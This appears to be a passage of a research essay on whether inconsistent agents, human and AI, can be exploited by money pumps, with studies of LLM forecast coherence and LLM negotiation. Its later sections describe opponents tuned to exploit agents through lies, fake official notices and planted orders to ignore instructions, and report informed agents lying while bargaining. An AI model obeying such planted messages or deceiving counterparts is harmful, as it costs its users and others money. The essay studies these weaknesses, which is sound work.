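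A market corrects traders' mistakes only when those mistakes lose them money. Suppose someone bids £5 for a bet that is worth £3 to them. If the price is £4, they overpay and have a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £6, they don't buy the bet, so they learn nothing from their mistake. The students traded each bet in a separate auction, so nobody made them pay for a mismatch between their two prices.

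Trading did reduce another inconsistency in the same experiment. People often demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The gap between selling and buying prices shrank over the six rounds. By the end, it was no longer statistically significant in market prices, though it still was in individual students' prices.

Other traders can't use this gap as a money pump. If someone will sell a mug for no less than $7 and buy one for no more than $3, a trader who buys the mug from them and sells it back loses at least $4. The owner loses by turning down good trades. So the research on the endowment effect is about practice at trading rather than exploitation.

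The best-known evidence comes from the economist John List, who reported in 2003 that the most experienced dealers in a sports card market didn't show the endowment effect. Perhaps people without the effect are more likely to become dealers. To test this, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, had the experimenter decide who got market experience, and found that experience alone could remove the effect. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, question what the dealers had learned. People may refuse to trade a mug for another good because they aren't sure which they prefer, or because they are wary of trading itself. Engelmann and Hollard suspect that the wariness matters more. If so, experience made the dealers comfortable with trading but didn't necessarily make their preferences more consistent.

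Some of the improvement in laboratory auctions may come from people drifting toward the last price they saw, rather than from learning. Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler that seems to show this. Ten people repeatedly traded coffee mugs. When the second-best bid set the price, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered theirs, so the gap between them closed. When the ninth-best bid set the price, the gap widened.

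Professional traders who were consistent in one respect could still be inconsistent in others. Loomes and colleagues cite another study by List, in which professional sports-card dealers, despite years of buying and selling, made a "more is less" error by putting a lower value on a bundle that contained more.

### How rival exploiters can protect their target

An inconsistent agent may also lose very little. In the lecture *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because they think it will save their life. The mistake costs them nothing, because competing shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if they think only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge them far more.

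Laibson applies the same idea to a Dutch book, using the term for any series of trades that leaves someone with strictly less. A consumer owns 3 units of food for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. On the first day they judge any plan by

$$\ln c_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln c_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln c_3$$

where each $c$ is the amount they eat that day. Today counts in full and each later day counts half. On the second day, that day will count in full and only the third will count half, but the consumer doesn't foresee this change.

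A single trader can exploit the consumer in two steps. On the first day, the trader offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units of food over the three days in place of 3, 2 and 1. The formula gives both plans the same score, so the consumer accepts, and the trader keeps the 0.17 units left over. By the second day, the consumer wants to eat more now and less tomorrow. The trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, and keeps another 0.16. The consumer ends up with less food on each of the three days than in the original plan.

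Now add a second trader. When the first offers a plan with 5.83 units in total, the second can offer 5.9 and still make a profit. The first then has to offer more, and so on until nobody keeps anything and the consumer gets all 6 units:

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

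The consumer still changes their mind, and still trades in a circle, but the circle costs nothing.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The intuition is that everyone trades at the same market prices, so consumers receive goods worth as much as those they give up. If prices hold steady, a series of such trades can't leave a consumer with less of everything, because that would be worth less than what they started with.

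The proof assumes that a consumer's satisfaction is a sum of separate amounts for each period, so it doesn't directly cover the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Similar logic applies, though. If one trader charges that agent $1 a swap, a rival can charge 50 cents, and competition should push the fee down toward the cost of handling the swap. But Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that Dutch books become plausible again when trading is costly and people misjudge what they will do later.

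Competition also doesn't prevent every bad result. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days and, after trading at fair prices, ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but on each of the three days the consumer would prefer the original plan.

Competition doesn't give firms a reason to correct their customers either. In Laibson's example, a printer cost $29.99 and the ink for four years of recommended use cost $2,400. Rival firms compete by cutting the price of the printer, and recover the money from buyers who didn't look up the cost of ink. A firm that explained this to customers would gain little, because they could then buy the cheap printer and avoid the expensive extras. These buyers lose money through ignorance rather than inconsistency, but the example shows that a competitive market can leave people's mistakes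 uncorrected.

The case that losses will make agents consistent is weaker if competition protects inconsistent consumers. Laibson describes two versions of the economists' argument: inconsistent consumers will go bankrupt, or they must be rare because we rarely see anyone lose everything to a money pump. But if competition protects these consumers, they can avoid bankruptcy indefinitely without changing, and the rarity of money pumps is weak evidence of how consistent people are.

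### What differs for a trained model

The people in Chu and Chu's experiment changed their answers after fewer than two losses on average. A language model usually doesn't change while it is in use, because its developer fixes its internal settings during training. It may adjust within a conversation, where it can read earlier trades, or across conversations if it keeps notes. Otherwise, earlier losses would not make it harder to exploit.

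The developer then has to make any lasting correction. This may be slower than a student learning from a lost bet, but one correction can reach every copy of the model at once. The experiments on people can't show how much such a correction would help with failures other than the one that prompted it.

Protection by competition doesn't require learning, so it should carry over to AI agents more easily. But it works only if the agent receives rival offers and takes the best one. An agent is in the same position as the consumer with a single trader if it accepts the first tolerable offer, or if an adaptive opponent has found a weakness in it that no competitor has found yet.

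## How much could a bettor be sure of winning from today's language models?

A researcher can measure how inconsistent an agent's stated probabilities are without placing a bet or waiting to see what happens. Andrews and Sarkar did this for 15 language models in September 2026. They treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and used a computer to find the bets with the highest guaranteed profit.

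### From prices to a sure profit

In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical daily move). It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges together make up the wide one, so the model should have given the wide range their combined probability, 0.7833.

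A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for about $0.261 in total, and sells the model a third of a ticket on the wide range for about $0.272. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one narrow range and pays out the same on the wide one. Otherwise no ticket pays, and in either case the bettor keeps the difference between the two prices, about $0.011.

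The model's forecast is also 0.011 away from being consistent. Raising both narrow ranges by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 makes the numbers add up, and no smaller adjustment would. The guaranteed profit equals this distance for any set of events:

$$\text{guaranteed profit} \;=\; \min_{q} \; \max_i \; |q_i - p_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $q$ is any consistent forecast. The formula picks the $q$ whose largest difference from the model's forecast is smallest.

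The bettor can't be sure of winning more than this distance. Suppose some consistent forecast is within 0.011 of the model's on every event, and that it gives the true chances. Tickets priced at the true chances earn nothing on average, so tickets at the model's prices earn an average of at most 0.011 per unit staked. The bettor's worst result can't be better than that average.

To see why the bettor can get that much, suppose an adversary sets the chances of each outcome to keep the bettor's average profit low. If the adversary moved first, the bettor would stake everything on the event whose price was furthest from its chance and earn the difference on average. The adversary would therefore choose the consistent forecast closest to the model's prices. By the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, the bettor does just as well by moving first. So some set of bets earns the full distance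 between that forecast and the prices whatever chances the adversary picks, even if one outcome is certain.

### What the models offered

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025, with two stocks for each day. They showed a model each stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked about the next day's return. Four ranges of return combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user, so the model never saw its other answers.

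The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. A bettor's guaranteed profit against it averaged 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too small to explain these results.

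At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199. A model that gave a probability of 0.7 to both an event and its complement would offer about the same profit. For GPT-OSS-120B, the equivalent would be a probability of 0.502 for each.

The other 13 models fell in between. They included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the leading commercial models of 2026 were less consistent on this test than GPT-OSS-120B, a free model from 2025. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for closer study because it did unusually well in early trials.

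The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the average squared error of the models' forecasts ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold. Two models can therefore forecast almost equally well and still differ greatly in how much a bettor could be sure of winning from them.

The models weren't offering bets, so nobody could have collected this money. The profit measures how inconsistent the models are. An agent that did trade at such prices could protect itself by charging a margin. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates an older result about agents that quote a range for each probability, buying tickets at the bottom of the range and selling them at the top. Such an agent is safe from a sure loss if some consistent forecast fits inside all its ranges.

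Adding a margin equal to the guaranteed profit on each side of every price is therefore always enough to prevent a guaranteed loss. For GPT-OSS-120B, the margin would average about 0.2 cents on a $1 ticket, which few customers would notice. For Mistral Small 3.2, it would average 20 cents, and honest customers would probably go elsewhere.

### How the way of asking changes the profit

In one set of experiments, Andrews and Sarkar then added a short note from the user to the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B. The forecasts became less consistent when the user wrote "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or mentioned having had coffee. Consistency fell most when the user expressed optimism, or admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Irrelevant details like these could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Optimism might convey something about the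 stock, but it should then shift all 14 probabilities consistently. The gut feeling may make the forecasts less consistent by pulling every answer toward 70%, including those about an event and its complement.

Useful information could also make the forecasts less consistent. Naming the company did so slightly, and adding a recent headline did so much more. Telling the model to count past returns in each range and start from those frequencies also made the forecasts much less consistent, although giving it the frequencies made them more consistent.

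A bettor could also profit by asking about combinations of events. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding questions about their joint movements raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, slightly more than the model's average profit in the original test. Having more tickets to choose from might alone explain the increase, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions. Profit was higher in sets where the joint events added up exactly to one of the simpler events, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. An agent that prices many connected events would give a bettor many such links to test.

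Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the inconsistency, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. The people Chu and Chu money-pumped also had their choices and prices side by side when they learned to make them agree. When the model answered the questions separately, its answers conflicted reliably. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. A bettor could therefore keep the model from reconciling its answers by asking each question in a new session, which would be easy if the agent serves many customers at once.

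Rewording a question can expose larger inconsistencies. Dragonevskiy applied the same measure to four small open models. Within a single question format, the models were close to consistent, with a median guaranteed profit of 0.024 or less. But when Dragonevskiy asked the same things as yes/no questions in Russian and true/false questions in English, the average profit from betting on the difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. Even the consistency within a format is partly misleading, because two of the models were almost certain of nearly everything, and extreme answers can be consistent with each other without being well founded.

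Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training can create this kind of conflict. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. 80% of those who assert it write formally, and 80% of those who deny it write casually. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. A bettor can buy a ticket for $0.20 in casual language, sell one for $0.80 in formal language, and keep $0.60 whether or not the claim is true.

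More data would not help, since this model already predicts the text as well as anything could. In that text, style is evidence of what an author thinks, so the model is right to use it. This becomes a problem when someone uses the model as a single adviser, because the style of a customer's question is not evidence about the claim. The gap between Russian and English answers fits this explanation but doesn't test it. As a remedy, Dragonevskiy proposes training models against a simulated bettor.

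A model's forecasts can also conflict over time. This happens when its current forecast differs from the average forecast it would give after seeing new data, weighted by how likely it thinks each possible set of data is. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the model is certain to lose to a bettor who exploits this difference.

### An earlier measure, and a repair that didn't spread

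Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already scored models by the profit a trader could guarantee. Their trader deals with an automated market that pays according to the logarithm of the price, so errors near 0 and 1 cost more. If a model gives $p$ to an event and $q$ to its complement, the trader's sure profit is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

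Under the logarithmic score, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.06. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs, because each sum differs from 1 by 0.1. The logarithmic score is worse for the second pair because a consistent model that gave 0.89 would have given 0.11 for the other probability, which is eleven times 0.01. Which measure is better depends on the bets an agent would face. With simple $1 tickets, a bettor earns the same from either pair.

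Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from models including GPT-4o and o1-preview on ten rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its complement should sum to one. As in the later study, the more consistent forecasters were more accurate, and for some rules about conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9. Andrews and Sarkar's method covers every rule that applies to a given set of events, so it also detects violations of rules that researchers might not think to check.

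Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that generated questions related to the one it had to answer, checked whether a bettor could make a sure profit from its answers, and adjusted them to remove that profit. The adjustments made its answers more consistent on the rules they targeted, but not on other rules, and did not make them more accurate.

The effects of training on outcomes may generalize more broadly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which a model trained on how its forecasts turned out also became more consistent by Paleka and colleagues' measure, though the training didn't aim at consistency.

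### Preferences that go in circles

A bettor's sure winnings are harder to estimate when a model's preferences are inconsistent. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper observed in 2025 that opponents can exploit language models directly, with Dutch books against their probabilities and money pumps against their cyclic preferences. But a few circular choices don't establish that a model has cyclic preferences. Language models choose partly at random, so a model with one settled ranking would sometimes pick an option it ranks lower.

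In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether chance could explain the cycles. If a model has a single ranking and makes random errors, it should choose more reliably between items further apart in that ranking. For example, if it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time.

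They had seven open models choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and potential victims of a runaway car. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than chance would explain. Keeping the wording and the order of the options the same didn't remove the cycles. For example, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

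Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them at random for each choice. Its choices can then form a cycle, like the majority votes of the company board in Bales's example. A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. This is some evidence for their explanation, but errors that are correlated across comparisons could produce the same pattern. Some of the cycles also look more like confusion than conflicting values. For example, Denver, the 19th-largest American city, came third in two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 41st in the main one.

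An agent with one ranking and some random error will refuse most bad offers, so a trader can exploit it only when it makes a mistake. An agent with a stable cycle of preferences will usually accept every swap. But the models in this study were choosing between jokes or between accident victims, and they didn't have to pay to change their choices.

### Choices about money

Cycles seem to be much rarer when the options have clear payoffs. Economists can look for cycles in ordinary purchases. Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2 on Monday, and an agent spends $10 on two apples and four bananas, though four apples and two bananas would have cost $8. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the agent spends $10 on four apples and two bananas, though Monday's basket would have cost $8. If its tastes haven't changed, its purchases imply that it would pay $2 to swap one basket for the other and $2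 to swap back, so a trader could collect $4.

One common score for such purchases is the share of each budget that would remain after shrinking the agent's budgets just enough to remove the conflict. This agent would score 0.8, because each budget would have to fall by a fifth. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 study. The study used only two goods at a time and fairly few budgets, so it may have missed conflicts that a longer search would find.

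Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separate consistency about payoffs from sensitivity to how someone presents the options. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. These are the scores for six of the models, where 1 is perfect:

| | Picks a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | Avoids cycles | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores an added portfolio that is clearly worse |
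|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

All 12 models favoured the better portfolio whenever one had both a higher return and a lower risk, and 11 of them avoided cycles more than 95% of the time. A trader would therefore rarely find a standard money pump. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models nearly always picked the one in the same position. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both, also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. A score of 0.5 in the last column means that the odds of choosing one over the other tripled or fell to a third. The addition seldom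 reversed a choice unless the original two were already close.

Buchanan and Foster consider the position bias harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. They offered each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before testing for cycles or looking at choices between better and worse portfolios. A trader could instead choose the order. If position can outweigh a small difference in value, the trader could put a slightly worse portfolio in the favoured position and, once the agent accepted it, offer one that was slightly worse again. The agent would lose little on each swap, but the losses would add up. Buchanan and Foster didn't test this, and the returns in their menus changed by at least one percentage point at a time, so it is unknown how small the steps would have to be.

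The models in this study also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. An agent that reasons first may do better. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility among language models, but substantially fewer when the models reasoned more before answering.

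## Do AI agents lose to opponents that search for their weaknesses?

Capable language models rarely accept a losing deal when they bargain with an opponent that has no particular plan for beating them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between agents built on nine models. Among the weakest models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that was worse for one side than walking away. The figure was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest.

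A weak model can therefore lose money without anyone exploiting it. Both agents had the formulas for their own profits, so many of these losses were probably mistakes in calculating what an offer was worth.

### Ordinary agents are poor exploiters

Most models also struggle to profit from another agent, even with inside information. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over groceries such as rice. In each round, both agents sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price. In some games, one agent knew the other's reservation value, while the other knew only a range.

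With all five models, the uninformed agent did better than the informed one, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed agent will get most of the gain. When only the seller was informed, sellers running on Claude Opus 4.7 got 28% of the available gain and buyers got 69%. With GPT-5.5, sellers got 41% and buyers got 59%.

The informed agents tried to mislead. A judge model rated their honesty at a little over 1 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness). The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, but they bargained harder, which helped them more than the extra information helped their opponents. They often opened with a price the other side could never have accepted, while the informed agents opened with softer offers and conceded more.

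Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in a more complicated negotiation. Two agents running on Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers scored each agent's result from 0, as bad as walking away, to 1, its ideal contract. In one set of 100 negotiations, they gave the seller a ranked list of what the buyer wanted and advised it never to concede those things without getting something in return.

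Compared with negotiations in which neither side had such a list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the list clearly didn't help. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's score again rose, by 0.070, and the seller's fell by 0.016.

The sellers had understood the list, since their written reasoning usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly. They then offered the buyer those things without asking for enough in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior ended up with almost the same price as sellers who kept theirs. Cosentino and colleagues also had both agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer. This didn't improve the deals, and with Qwen3-235B, informed agents reached agreement less often.

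These results are not evidence of inconsistency. The informed agents bargained weakly, and because their information was true, credulity can't explain their results either. If most agents are this bad at using an advantage, an inconsistent agent may be fairly safe from exploitation by them.

But training can remove that protection. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible from bargaining, it got better deals and became less honest.

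### An opponent selected for profit

Wang and colleagues made a large improvement to an opponent without training a model. They repeatedly rewrote its instructions and kept the versions that earned the most, trying at most about 60 versions against each target. The opponent always ran on GPT-5.2. The targets were six models, including GPT-5.2, and they didn't change during the search. Each target then played 20 games against the original opponent and 20 against the best version found.

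They used four games:

- Ultimatum bargaining: the players divide 100, and each pays a cost of 30 if they agree.
- Bilateral trade: a buyer who values a computer rental at 80 bargains with a seller whose cost is 40.
- Public project: each player gains 70 if their secret contributions add up to at least 100. Otherwise they get their money back.
- Auction: two bidders who each value an item at 30 submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.

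In each of the first three games, the most the players can gain between them is 40, and either can get zero by refusing to deal or contributing nothing. If the opponent gains more than 40, the target must have done worse than by refusing. These are the average gains per game in ultimatum bargaining:

| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search |
|---|---|---|---|
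| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the players split the gain almost evenly. Afterwards, every target lost money on average. The opponent gained least against GPT-5.2, even though Kimi-K2 lost less, because GPT-5.2 often made no deal. Any deal creates a total gain of 40, but the average results for GPT-5.2 and its opponent add up to only 26, which implies 13 deals in 20 games. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 on average in those deals. The other five targets made a deal in every game.

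The opponent also did much better in the other games. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full cost of the public project in all 20 games, spending at least 100 to gain 70. It also lost every auction to an opponent that paid an average of 0.85 for an item worth 30. In bilateral trade, five of the six targets sold below cost on average. GPT-5.2 did not, but its opponent's average gain still rose from 17.85 to 36.75, which left GPT-5.2 with at most 3.25 of the 40 available.

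GPT-5.2 lost money to a copy of itself, so a more capable opponent can't explain that loss. The copy's advantage was a few dozen attempts to find instructions that worked.

### Lies, planted orders and low offers

The largest loss in ultimatum bargaining probably occurred because the target believed a false claim. In one sample message, the opponent proposes keeping 95 and giving the target 5, but claims that the software displays the two shares in reverse. An agent that believed this would think it was getting 95. A 95–5 split gives the opponent a gain of exactly 65, its average gain against GPT-OSS-120B.

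Other messages imitated official notices. One told a bidder that the system would reject any bid above 3. Another told a seller that its score depended on accepting quickly. Wang and colleagues write that the opponent didn't mainly rely on prompt injection, but that depends on what counts as prompt injection. They sort the messages into 21 tactics, and the samples for six of these explicitly tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions or strategy. The agents were in a test, which may have made a notice about scoring more believable than it would be in a shop.

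Some messages contain no claim that would make a losing deal look profitable. In one, a buyer offers $34 for the rental that costs the seller $40 and asks for the lowest price that would be an easy yes. A seller that accepted $34 would be making a dominated choice, and a false belief wouldn't explain it. The seller would be inconsistent if it accepted this offer but would refuse $34 when the buyer offered it more bluntly.

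Wang and colleagues don't report how much each tactic earned, and they didn't repeat the losing offers without the false claims, so the share of the losses caused by inconsistency is unknown. Inconsistency probably caused the smaller part, because the most extreme deals seem to need a lie or a planted order.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* gives another example of agents believing their opponents' lies. In this 2026 market simulation, researchers revised a group of saboteurs' instructions six times. The first versions did little damage, because honest agents trusted the public record of trades over unsupported claims. In later versions, the saboteurs built their lies around real entries in that record. The most effective attack combined such lies with a flood of time-wasting offers and reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%.

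A search can also find emotions that help an opponent bargain. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) evolved sequences of emotions for a buyer to express while haggling over goods from Craigslist. A program told the buyer which emotion to express at each turn, such as anger, and favoured the sequences that saved the most money in the fewest rounds. Buyers using the evolved sequences saved more than buyers with no emotional instructions or a single fixed emotion.

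A seller that accepts a price from an angry buyer that it would refuse from a calm one may be inconsistent, or it may be treating the anger as evidence that the buyer is about to leave. An angry buyer may also make lower offers. Long and colleagues' design doesn't separate these explanations.

### Absurd stories

Tricks that shouldn't work even on an agent that believes them are better evidence of inconsistency. For *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (May 2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles and turn each one into about 12 negotiating strategies, for a total of around 30,000. Many were ridiculous. In one, based on an article about neural networks, a buyer claims that a mathematical problem in its wallet software prevents it from paying more than $3.

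They tested the strategies in a market with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, and the two had five turns to agree on a price. When GPT-5 played itself 1,000 times without any special strategy, neither side made a losing deal. When a GPT-5 buyer used the generated strategies, GPT-5 sellers accepted less than $4 a bean in 0.5% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B sellers in 17.1%.

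The strategies probably caused GPT-5's losses. It lost none of 1,000 ordinary games, and the chance of that would be under 1% if it lost 0.5% of ordinary games too. The figure for Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret, because Huang and colleagues report ordinary games only for GPT-5. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment made losing deals about as often when nobody was trying to trick them as when someone was.

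A seller that believes the story about the wallet still does better by keeping a bean worth $4 than by selling it for $3. The same is true if it believes another of the stories, in which a treaty caps the price at $2. Credulity alone therefore can't explain the sales. Huang and colleagues also observed that agents often refused the same low prices when the buyer used ordinary pressure. Accepting an offer with an irrelevant story and refusing it without one is close to the definition of inconsistency, though the researchers don't report a test that held the price fixed and changed only the story.

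Other stories exploit the seller's credulity. A seller that believes a climate crisis will soon make its beans worthless has a good reason to sell them for $2. Huang and colleagues don't say how much of the losses came from each kind of story.

Their explanation is that developers train models to resist tricks that work on people, so a model has no prepared response to a trick that would make a person laugh, and it plays along because it is trying to be helpful. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. It also does not fit well with Wang and colleagues' results, where familiar tactics, such as posing as an official, were among the most profitable messages. Huang and colleagues, however, found that models resisted appeals to authority.

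The difference may lie in how the opponents chose their tactics. Huang and colleagues averaged over a huge pool of strategies not fitted to any particular seller, while Wang and colleagues kept only what worked against one target. Even at a loss rate of 0.5%, an opponent could try thousands of stories in private and then use only the ones that worked. The danger depends on whether a story that works once keeps working, which the Microsoft study doesn't report.

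### Giving ground to the first price

Newer models had the opposite problem in another Microsoft test, avoiding obvious disasters but gaining almost nothing. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, also from May 2026, had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash buy a product for a user. The seller, always Gemini 3 Flash, opened with a price above the user's maximum. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but usually at a price close to that maximum.

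GPT-4.1 barely tried to bargain. The other three usually gathered information and made counter-offers but ended up with very little. The sellers in these games had no instructions to manipulate anyone, so these results show weak bargaining.

Microsoft Research then added manipulative sellers, some with carefully designed tactics and some with absurd ones. The agents more often refused to deal with these sellers, and when they did deal, they got similarly poor prices. However, a deal at the user's limit and a deal beyond it both score zero, so the scores can't show whether manipulation turned poor deals into losing ones. In a second task, arranging meetings, scores could fall further. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely refused manipulative requests and accepted much worse meeting times than they did from ordinary counterparts.

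The seller's high opening price may explain some of the poor purchases through anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgments toward it. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) looked for anchoring in 100 negotiations in which a model played both buyer and seller. The seller's cost varied between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. With each price measured by its position between cost and value, the rank correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

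These correlations overstate the evidence. Suppose every seller opened at 55 and every pair settled at 50, whatever their costs and values. The opening would have no influence on the outcome, but both positions would tend to be higher when the seller's cost was lower, so they would correlate. Something like this may have happened, because the models often opened at 50 or another round number regardless of cost. Cosentino and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the car prices themselves. They also found that the final price depended strongly on the opening price, and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

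Even real anchoring isn't always inconsistent. A high opening price may suggest that the seller has a high cost, which a buyer is right to consider. An experimenter could remove this reason by telling the buyer that a computer had picked the opening price at random. If the price still affected the deal, the buyer would be responding to a number it knew was meaningless.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses a broader standard. In auctions, markets and public goods games, it compares agents' play with an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The agents conceded too much and gave way to anchors and pressure. But an agent can depart from equilibrium because it overestimates how tough its opponent is, so the comparison measures bad play of every kind, not just inconsistency.

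*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proves for two negotiation games that no single strategy does best against every opponent. In these games, an agent that never adjusts to its opponent will therefore do worse than it could against some opponents, however consistent it is.

Stronger models take more from weaker ones as well. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reports that in over 5,000 games with more than 30 models, more capable agents increased the total gain and also extracted more from weaker opponents. Ríos and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually earned more than its opponent as either buyer or seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly as both. A weak agent can lose in this way even if its preferences are perfectly consistent.

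### Whether the losses lead to repairs

Agents don't reliably correct themselves. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* found that models may fail to adapt even when they are asked to and can see the record of their earlier negotiations with the same opponent.

To reduce these losses, Wang and colleagues collected the games in which a target model had done worst and had the model summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added the rules to its instructions and had it play the same opponent again. In ultimatum bargaining, GPT-OSS-120B went from an average loss of 25 to a gain of 7, and GPT-5.2 from a loss of 13.1 to a gain of 9.3. All six models gained on average. The rules also turned average losses into gains in bilateral trade and the public project, and in the auctions the opponent no longer won at very low prices.

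The repaired agents still did much worse than before the search, when they typically got nearly 20. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 1.55. The agents had learned to avoid deals that left them with a loss, by refusing them or settling for slightly better ones, but not how to get a fair share from this opponent.

General advice helps less. Microsoft Research instructed its agents to consult every source of information and push for the best outcome for the user. GPT-5.4 improved most, capturing an extra 12% of the available gain in the marketplace and 21% when arranging meetings. GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

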